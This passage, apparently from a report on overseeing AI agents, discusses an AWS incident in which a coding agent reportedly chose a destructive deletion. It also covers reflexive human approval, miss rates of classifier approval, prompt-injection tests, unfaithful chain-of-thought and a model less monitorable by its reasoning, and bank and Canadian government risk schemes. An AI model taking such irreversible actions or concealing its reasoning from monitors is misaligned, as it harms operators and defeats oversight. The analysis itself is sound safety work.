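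Amazon rejects that story as inaccurate and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, meaning that the settings controlling what someone may do were wrong. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder places the region in mainland China. The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon first told reporters that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false".

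Amazon's account is fairly informative about what the engineer expected. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So someone believed that the engineer's role, and therefore the agent's, had fewer permissions than it did.

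Employees said in the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that the agent had that access because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but nobody did.

The service came back, but the public knows little about what Kiro reported to the engineers. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders have only a company statement and an account from unnamed sources.

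Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same damage. According to The Decoder, it called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that they make mistakes more often. But if the newspaper's account is correct, the agent chose the deletion that the role allowed, so its judgment mattered too. An engineer with the same access might have picked a smaller repair. A company that gives an agent a person's full permissions assumes the agent will use them about as sensibly as the person would, and Amazon has published no evidence on that point.

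Retellings have exaggerated the incident's scale. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a "13-hour AWS regional outage", although Amazon and Reuters both describe an interruption to one service. The small scale matters for judging the harm, but much less for judging the control that failed, because the same kind of role could have covered a more important system. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

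### Human approval

Peer review and permission prompts both rely on the approver understanding the action. Claude Code's standard settings long required users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used that control in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

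Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges other possible causes, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks. Interrupting is also of little use when one command can erase a database in a second.

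The same researchers examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. They used Claude, the company's model, to classify each one:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions;
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The middle figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were also involved in fewer of the actions on complex goals, 67% for the most complex compared with 87% for the simplest.

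The last figure is low, but it is a share of single actions, and an agent may take hundreds in one task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, with none in most tasks and many in a few. Anthropic sees little of the systems around each action, so the classification may not account for a customer's backups. Some of the riskiest actions may have been simulated tests.

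Anthropic's engineers first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. This does not by itself prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe to approve.

But it does explain how approval becomes a reflex. Suppose a programmer sees 200 prompts a day, and 1 in 500 is dangerous. Reading each one for ten seconds takes her 33 minutes a day, and she finds a dangerous command about once every two and a half days. On all the other prompts, clicking quickly has the same result as reading carefully and gets her back to work sooner, so she is almost never penalized for it.

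Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study of how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

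These testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a company's live systems. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the result in an announcement that automatic approval would become the default for many users. But low stakes alone can't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it occurred among people in the same artificial setting.

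Data from Claude Code suggests that people give more thought to a few meaningful decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The agent presents a plan once and describes the work in terms the user can judge. The two rates measure different things, however, because a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous.

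### Automatic approval and its error rates

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most approvals to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's request and the action but removes the agent's commentary, so that a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence the decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions.

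Adding the second stage blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

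In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up some work, the classifier treated the request as consent to overwrite the shared history. People make this error too, and it is hard to remove because users rarely say in a short request what they would not allow.

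Miss rates vary widely between tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, used tasks that deliberately left the scope of the user's permission unclear. The classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions in that evaluation, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that automatic approval missed |
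|---|---|
| Attempts to send data outside, generated for the test (1,000) | 5.7% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had made improvements | 7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request (52) | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (128 scenarios) | 81% |

Each of these figures depends on how the testers chose the dangerous actions, so none is the classifier's overall miss rate. The tester study used obviously dangerous commands, which are easier for the classifier to catch, while the ambiguous tasks focus on its known weakness. Anthropic also changed the classifier between some of the tests. A company should look for the row that most resembles its own work, which may be the last one if its engineers give vague instructions about shared systems.

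The tester study allows a direct comparison between people and the classifier because both judged the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, only slightly more than the 937 that the classifier caught alone. Anthropic found a similar advantage in real use, where 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. That evidence is weaker because all the sessions had already triggered a safety flag and the users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

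A separate evaluation tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. If the 720 trials were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. Counting each scenario only once raises that upper bound to about 4%. Real attackers will also write new scenarios, which these bounds don't cover.

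How much automatic approval helps depends on what the agent has permission to do. The production database described earlier could tolerate one destructive mistake in a million commands. If the agent attempts one in every 2,000 commands, a reviewer who misses 86% of them lets through about 1 in 2,300. A classifier that misses 17% lets through about 1 in 12,000, which is still about 85 times the tolerable rate. If the owner also keeps a tested backup that cuts the cost of a mistake from $50,000 to $500, the tolerable rate rises to 1 in 10,000, and the classifier is just good enough.

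Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and does not claim that the classifier is enough for the riskiest work. Judging by its tester study, a second engineer who examines one proposed change a day has a fair chance of noticing a problem, but someone who has been clicking through prompts all afternoon probably does not.

### The agent's stated reasoning

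A reviewer could judge an action better if they knew why the agent chose it. Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. This looks like the record of reasons at level 4 of the IEEE 7001 scale for investigators, but it is one only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the result.

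Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

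*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs, they acknowledged the hint that had changed their answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9% of those that exploited the tendency to agree with the user.

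Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may omit it simply because they are short. Either way, someone who reads only the agent's summary may miss an influence that the working reveals. The exact percentages deserve some caution because, in earlier work on the same 10,276 influenced answers, Young found that three methods of judging faithfulness gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

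Multiple-choice questions may understate how useful reasoning is for harder work, because a model can often choose between four options without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models can also keep producing steps long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats the difficulty of the task as central to whether written steps affect the answer. This suggests that a coding agent's reasoning about a complicated repair may be more informative than the sentence it writes before a routine deletion, even though the deletion can do more damage.

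*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested agents more directly, using a poker simulator in which every decision had a correct reference action. It checked whether an agent's decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched its decision. When agents marked their decisions clearly, their actions differed from those decisions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Most errors occurred between the reasoning and the decision, where agents sometimes misapplied rules they had just stated.

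If that holds outside poker, a log of an agent's decisions is more trustworthy than a log of its reasons. An engineer who reads "delete the old table" can expect the agent to do it, but has less reason to trust the explanation above it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome. Even accurate reasoning may not prevent harm. *Mind the GAP* (2026) includes a measure for cases in which a model mentions a risk in its reasoning and still takes the forbidden action.

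Reading the agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports the 2025 study's conclusion that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 task in 1,000, and monitoring its reasoning catches 40% of those cases with no false alarms. An alarm then shows that the agent did something harmful, but reasoning that looks clean only lowers the chance of harm to about 1 in 1,700.

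Monitoring can also reveal less about a new model than about its predecessor. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, the model's technical documentation describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

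OpenAI said the findings came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reported that Astra was better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

That last result would be more reassuring if monitorability had stayed the same. The monitor may raise fewer flags because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more, and a monitor that relies partly on the model's reasoning cannot fully distinguish the two. OpenAI's other tests, of whether the model respects security boundaries, are better evidence because actions remain visible whatever the reasoning contains. The company concluded that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour beyond reading its chain of thought.

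Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that repeats some of the model's internal computation and so could let it do more without writing anything down. Some outside experts did not necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further in later models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

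### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent needs test results for the model together with its tools, permissions and approval system. A safety test of the model alone does not cover the whole product, just as a sandbox test does not cover a production database.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for safety information about 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They collected what developers had published by the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

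The index has eight safety entries for each of 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 entries are empty. Claude Code is the only agent with all eight filled in. Agents for business workflows have the most gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. They should have fewer gaps than chat-based agents if they have deeper access to company records. Customers can configure the permissions and safeguards of many business agents without being able to inspect the model, and the developer cannot test every combination they might choose.

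A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agent, since Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, did not test the agents themselves, and received substantive comments from only 4 of the 30 developers. But private results are not much help to a buyer who can't read them. Nine developers did publish capability scores, which partly answer the first question people have about an agent but don't address the second.

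The information most relevant to the Replit and Kiro incidents was often missing too. The index found documented sandboxing for 9 agents, detailed records of actions with visible reasoning for 10, and a documented way to pause or stop 20. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to pause or stop them. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found that developers shared plenty about capabilities but little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

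A customer can fill some of these gaps without the developer's help. Before giving an agent production access, the customer's engineers can list every action its credentials allow, including what a rule for "just Python" permits. They can tell the agent to attempt a forbidden change on a copy of the system and see whether anything other than the instruction stops it. They can also delete the copy and time how long it takes to restore from a backup, without relying on the agent to say whether that is possible. They cannot easily measure how often the agent will attempt something destructive. They need the developer's figures from real use for that, with the number of sessions, the permissions in force and the method for counting failures.

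## AI agents in banks

Banks already give agents a good deal of office work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at DBS, a Singaporean bank, draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At BNY, an American bank, 20,000 employees are building agents on an in-house platform. A draft that a banker reads before signing is fairly safe. Letting an agent release payments or file reports with the authorities is riskier, because the bank can't undo either.

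### What US regulators ask for

Banks have long used mathematical models, for instance to decide who gets a loan. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told banks to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year. People with no stake in a model were to validate it by checking its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its output with what happened.

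The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Its main principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the guidance, this takes incentives, competence and influence. For example, validators have the wrong incentives if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, and they have no influence if nobody has to answer their objections.

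In April 2026 three US federal agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing model risk in banks, with SR 26-2. A footnote in the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose controls for them through its own risk management. Even for the models the guidance covers, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

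The exclusion probably changed less for agents than it appears. SR 11-7 covered systems that turn data into quantitative estimates, which would include an agent's risk score but probably not the memo the agent writes about it. For more qualitative methods, a footnote recommended only "a rigorous control process".

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that US banking agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In October 2026, according to unnamed sources, regulators were asking banks what limits they set on agents, how they approve and audit an agent's actions, and how they would shut one down. Reuters reported this in a story published by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

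In a framework issued for its examiners in November, the OCC (2026) wrote that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

But the framework creates no new requirements or expectations, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. American banks still largely decide for themselves what evidence they need before relying on an agent.

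### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for that evidence, the Agent Reliability Profile. They circulated it as a working draft in September 2026 with sponsorship from MLCommons, a non-profit. Hsu used to run the OCC as Acting Comptroller.

A profile covers a single deployment of an agent at a particular bank, including the model version, the software around it, the agent's tools and credentials, where it runs and who is accountable for it. A vendor's test results can support a profile but can't replace it, because the vendor tested the product without the bank's credentials, data and settings.

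Each profile makes one claim, that the agent works reliably within its operating boundary. The boundary has four parts:

- the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does without a person;
- the operating domain, which covers the task, data, customers and jurisdiction;
- a list of permitted actions and a list of prohibited ones;
- the controls around the agent, such as approval steps, payment caps and logs.

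The claim no longer holds if the agent goes outside any of the four.

Hsu and colleagues adapted the autonomy tiers partly from the automation levels for cars. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the work | Not applicable |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, when a person asks | The person |
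| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person's approval for every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |
| U | Unknown, because the bank has not specified the boundary or the fallback | Undefined |

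A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 card-fraud system approves or declines payments in milliseconds, but only within preset rules. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup has stopped paying attention.

The permitted and prohibited lists draw on twelve classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Examples | How reversible |
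|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions or case files | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
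| A7 Communicate outside | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Make bounded transactions | Place a hold, block a card | Partially |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
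| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

These ratings describe typical cases. A bank can unblock a card in a minute, but that may be too late for a customer trying to pay for a hotel abroad. Reading data is in the lowest class even though nobody can take back leaked data. Hsu and colleagues exclude data theft from the profile's scope and record data sensitivity separately.

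The list of prohibited actions is useful because an examiner can compare it with the agent's credentials. A group of agents is harder to check. If one agent retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone, so the profile has to cover the whole chain.

### Reclassifying an agent when approval is a reflex

The line between T2 and T3 depends on how people behave. A bank may configure an agent to wait for approval, but if the log shows that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent from T2 to T3. If the bank's board allows only T2 for that task, the bank would then have to fix the review process or stop using the agent for the task.

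A bank can judge whether its reviewers are checking an agent's proposals by how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them exactly what the action will affect. If an agent's summaries take two minutes to read but the typical approval in the log takes four seconds, the reviewers can't be reading them.

As with coding agents, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, so the bank also plants proposals that are wrong but harmless. If a reviewer approves one, the bank blocks it before it takes effect. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule puts their miss rate below 10%. Planting errors may also improve reviews by giving reviewers a reason to keep reading.

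Hsu and colleagues have not set the thresholds, which they say need field testing. They also want protections for staff, since a bank could use the same logs to punish slow or careless reviewers. They leave open whether catching planted errors predicts how a reviewer will react to a real, unusual one.

Such an agent may not qualify as T3. A T3 agent asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A T2 agent may have no such triggers, because its designers expected a person to check every material action. If that person has stopped checking, there may be no effective fallback, which is closer to Hsu and colleagues' description of U.

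### What blocks a profile and what ends it

A floor is a minimum requirement that the agent either passes or fails. If it fails any floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the other results are. For example, a payments agent might complete 999 of 1,000 test transfers correctly but try to release money without permission in the remaining one. Its average would be excellent, but it would fail a floor that allows no attempts at prohibited actions.

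Several kinds of change normally void a profile:

- use in a new domain;
- a new class of action with more serious consequences;
- removal of a critical control;
- new access, or a new owner;
- new ways for agents to delegate to one another;
- a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

A profile also expires, after one month in both of the draft's worked examples, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year. The shorter period suits software that vendors update often, but a bank can retest after an update only if the vendor discloses it.

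Testing every agent separately would be impractical on a platform like BNY's. Hsu and colleagues propose giving such a platform its own profile, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. Each agent's profile would then refer to the platform's. This saves work, but one agent that got past the limit would void the platform's profile and every profile that depends on it. They acknowledge that risk and describe large-scale testing of such platforms as an unsolved problem.

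### Three levels of assurance

The form is the same at every level of assurance, but the evidence behind it differs.

| Level | Who does what | What the bank may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings but doesn't run the agent | This is what it believes it has deployed |
| 2, validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | It found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested |
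| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests there | The same, with someone else doing the testing |

Even Level 1 can uncover problems. For example, if a policy says an agent has read-only access but its credential allows changes, the profile has to record the conflict. At Level 2, the bank tests what the credential actually allows.

A bank can reach different levels for the four parts of the boundary, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of them. If an assessor has verified the domain, actions and controls but the bank has only asserted the autonomy tier, the whole profile is Level 1. That seems right, because a regulator with good evidence that an agent can't move money still doesn't know whether anyone reads its recommendations.

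None of the levels lets a bank compare its agent with another bank's, so Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark in which an assessor runs agents in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. The results would be comparable, but the test environment would be less like each bank's real conditions.

### A worked example: financial-crime alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that may be money laundering, and analysts decide which alerts to report to the authorities. SR 26-2 also replaced US regulators' separate statement on managing the models behind such systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

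In Hsu and colleagues' example, an agent works through each alert, drafts a narrative and recommends an outcome. It handles two patterns in retail accounts. One is structuring, in which someone splits up deposits to avoid a reporting threshold, and the other is money that moves through an account unusually fast. Hsu and colleagues describe in general terms what would disprove each part of a claim, and their criteria translate into tests like these:

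| Part of the claim | What the bank claims | How a tester could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: an analyst approves every outcome | Show from the log, or with planted errors, that analysts approve by reflex |
| Domain | Only the two patterns, in retail accounts | Give the agent a sanctions-evasion case and see it carry on |
| Actions | It may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but not close cases, file reports, freeze accounts or contact customers | Find a credential that lets it close a case |
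| Controls | Read-only customer data, analyst approval, and a record that preserves the evidence | Change a customer record with the agent's credential, or find a decision with no evidence on file |

The example sets four minimum requirements. The agent must not attempt a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact, and it must not invent facts in a narrative. It must recognise cases outside its domain often enough to meet a threshold, but the draft gives no figure for this. The bank must also verify that the agent handles customer data properly.

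The controls can stop only some of these failures. The agent can't file a report if its credentials don't permit it. But no permission setting stops it from inventing a transaction in a narrative, so the bank depends on the analyst to notice.

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 alerts a month and the bank finds no invented facts in 300 test narratives. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or 200 narratives a month. If analysts catch half of those, 100 get through. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 clean narratives. Checking each against the case file for ten minutes takes 500 hours, or about three people working full-time for a month, and by then the profile has expired. The bank could get some of this evidence with less work by having a second analyst recheck a random sample of real cases.

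The floors also don't cover closing an alert about real money laundering, the mistake that matters most to the bank. An agent that recommended closing every alert in its domain could pass all four if its narratives were accurate. Its poor accuracy should appear in the test results at Levels 2 and 3, but none of the floors would stop the bank from issuing the profile. The example covers whether the agent avoids forbidden actions much more thoroughly than whether it does its job. A bank using the example should add a floor for missed cases, based on old alerts whose correct outcome experienced investigators have agreed on.

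### What the proposal leaves open

Hsu and colleagues think riskier agents may need more assurance, but they don't say which agents need which level. A bank can choose its own level unless a regulator or standards body requires one. The cheapest level will therefore probably be the most common, and some banks may use it even for risky agents. Level 3 depends on rules for who qualifies as an independent assessor and which conflicts of interest would rule one out, but Hsu and colleagues haven't settled either.

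The profile also leaves fairness, explainability, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. This keeps the profile manageable, but a customer might assume that "reliable" covers them. The alert agent could flag people from one country far more often than others with similar transactions and still meet every floor. The agent also gives the analyst reasons for each recommendation, but the profile does not establish whether those reasons actually led to the recommendation.

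### Other ways to sort agents by risk

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, has published a toolkit for supervisors. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, supervisors consider how complex an AI system is, how closely people oversee it and how much harm it could do to clients and markets. In assessing harm, they include whether clients can get redress effectively, which the profile does not cover.

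IOSCO distinguishes four degrees of human involvement. In the middle two, a system with a human "in the loop" acts only if the person approves, while a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless the person objects. But someone who approves everything by reflex gets the same result as someone who never objects. The profile's check of the approval log is meant to catch reflexive approval, so a supervisor could use it along with IOSCO's categories.

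In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. They see SAFR and the profile scheme as complementary, since SAFR's checks can enforce the boundary that a profile describes.

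Checks of this kind could also help with agents that a bank did not set up, because the bank can refuse an action the customer hasn't authorised even if it can't test every agent its customers use. US lawmakers have raised concerns about reports of outside agents acting without authorisation in consumers' bank accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

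A third scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), gives each agent a single risk tier. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. It also uses five autonomy levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch.

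An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at the observer level. Otherwise, it is medium risk if it scores 2 on any dimension and low risk if all its scores are 1. Liu and colleagues also count an average score of 1.5 or more as medium risk, which they say helps to separate medium from low. This rule never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier.

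The rule for high scores keeps a serious risk from disappearing in an average, but it puts most useful bank agents in the same tier. The alert agent can only draft and recommend, yet it would be high risk because it reads regulated customer data. An agent that sends wire transfers on its own would also be high risk. The OCC's approach would separate the two because an unauthorised transfer usually does more harm than a poor draft.

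The high tier's recommended controls include third-party validation, which is roughly the profile's Level 3. If a regulator used ARC to decide which agents need that level, banks would have to pay for outside tests of nearly every agent that handles customer records. The profile's separate lists would allow a narrower rule, such as requiring Level 3 only for agents that can move funds, file with regulators or change access.

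Of these schemes, only SR 11-7 has a long record, with fifteen years of use, mostly on models much simpler than agents. Hsu and colleagues report no completed profile for a real deployment, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate ARC on an illustrative example. SAFR is a reference model, though Hsu and colleagues report that some agent-building platforms already perform similar checks.

Hsu and colleagues plan to test first whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. A bank could try this now by giving two teams the same twenty agents and comparing the tiers and action classes they choose. If the teams often disagree about which agents are T2, a regulator can't rely on the label, and the bank will learn this before paying an assessor.

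## Automated decisions about people: Canada's directive and the EU AI Act

A bank can stop using an agent it finds unreliable, but someone applying for a visa or a benefit can't avoid the software a government uses, because only that government can grant the application. She may not even know that software helped make the decision. If the software is wrong, she suffers the consequences, while the officials who chose to rely on it may never hear about the error. Canada and the European Union both have rules that these officials and their suppliers must follow before the software is used. Canada scores each system and bases the duties on that score, while the EU lists uses of AI and sets duties for each group of uses.

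### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2019. It covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, hiring a public servant or opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so it covers a program that only scores an applicant or summarises her file for the officer. It does not cover email spam filters.

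About 97 institutions must follow the directive. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own legislation, or experiments that affect no real clients. It also exempts systems from before April 2020, unless a department has significantly changed them since.

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system the directive covers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes it as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. (The Secretariat sets administrative rules for the rest of the federal government.) Each answer is worth a number of points that depends on how much risk it adds or removes. The risk questions cover six areas:

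| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating and the legal authority for it | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as what it can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it learns and can explain its output | 9 | 15 |
| Decision, the type of decision involved | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, including how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it | 20 | 52 |
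| Data, such as personal information and its security classification | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The safeguard questions are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting the people affected, keeping an audit trail and offering a way to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), it subtracts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

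The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to find out which duties to plan for. It fills it in again before launch to check that the answers still describe the system it built, and publishes this second version.

### Weaknesses of the score

Because the points are added together, low scores in some areas can hide a severe risk in another. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision, 60 points, and nothing in the other four areas would have about 36% of the total, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". This is an extreme case, since a real system would score something elsewhere. But it means that harm to people, however great, cannot bring a system to Level III unless the system also scores points in areas such as data. ARC, the framework for classifying agents, has the opposite problem, because one top score is enough for the highest tier.

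The deduction can also move a system down a level. A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. If it qualifies for the deduction, it drops to about 81 points, or 48%, and falls into Level II, where the rules are lighter. Rewarding departments for safeguards is sensible, but the points for safeguards are also added together, so good privacy measures can help earn a deduction from a score that is high for some other reason.

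The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for measures it can't confirm. But on questions about risks, it makes a system appear safer the less the department knows about it. Hsu and colleagues handle this better by including a separate "unknown" tier in their profile for bank agents.

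### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to make systems more transparent, strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring. The table below follows the government's 2024 draft of the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The adopted text may differ in places.

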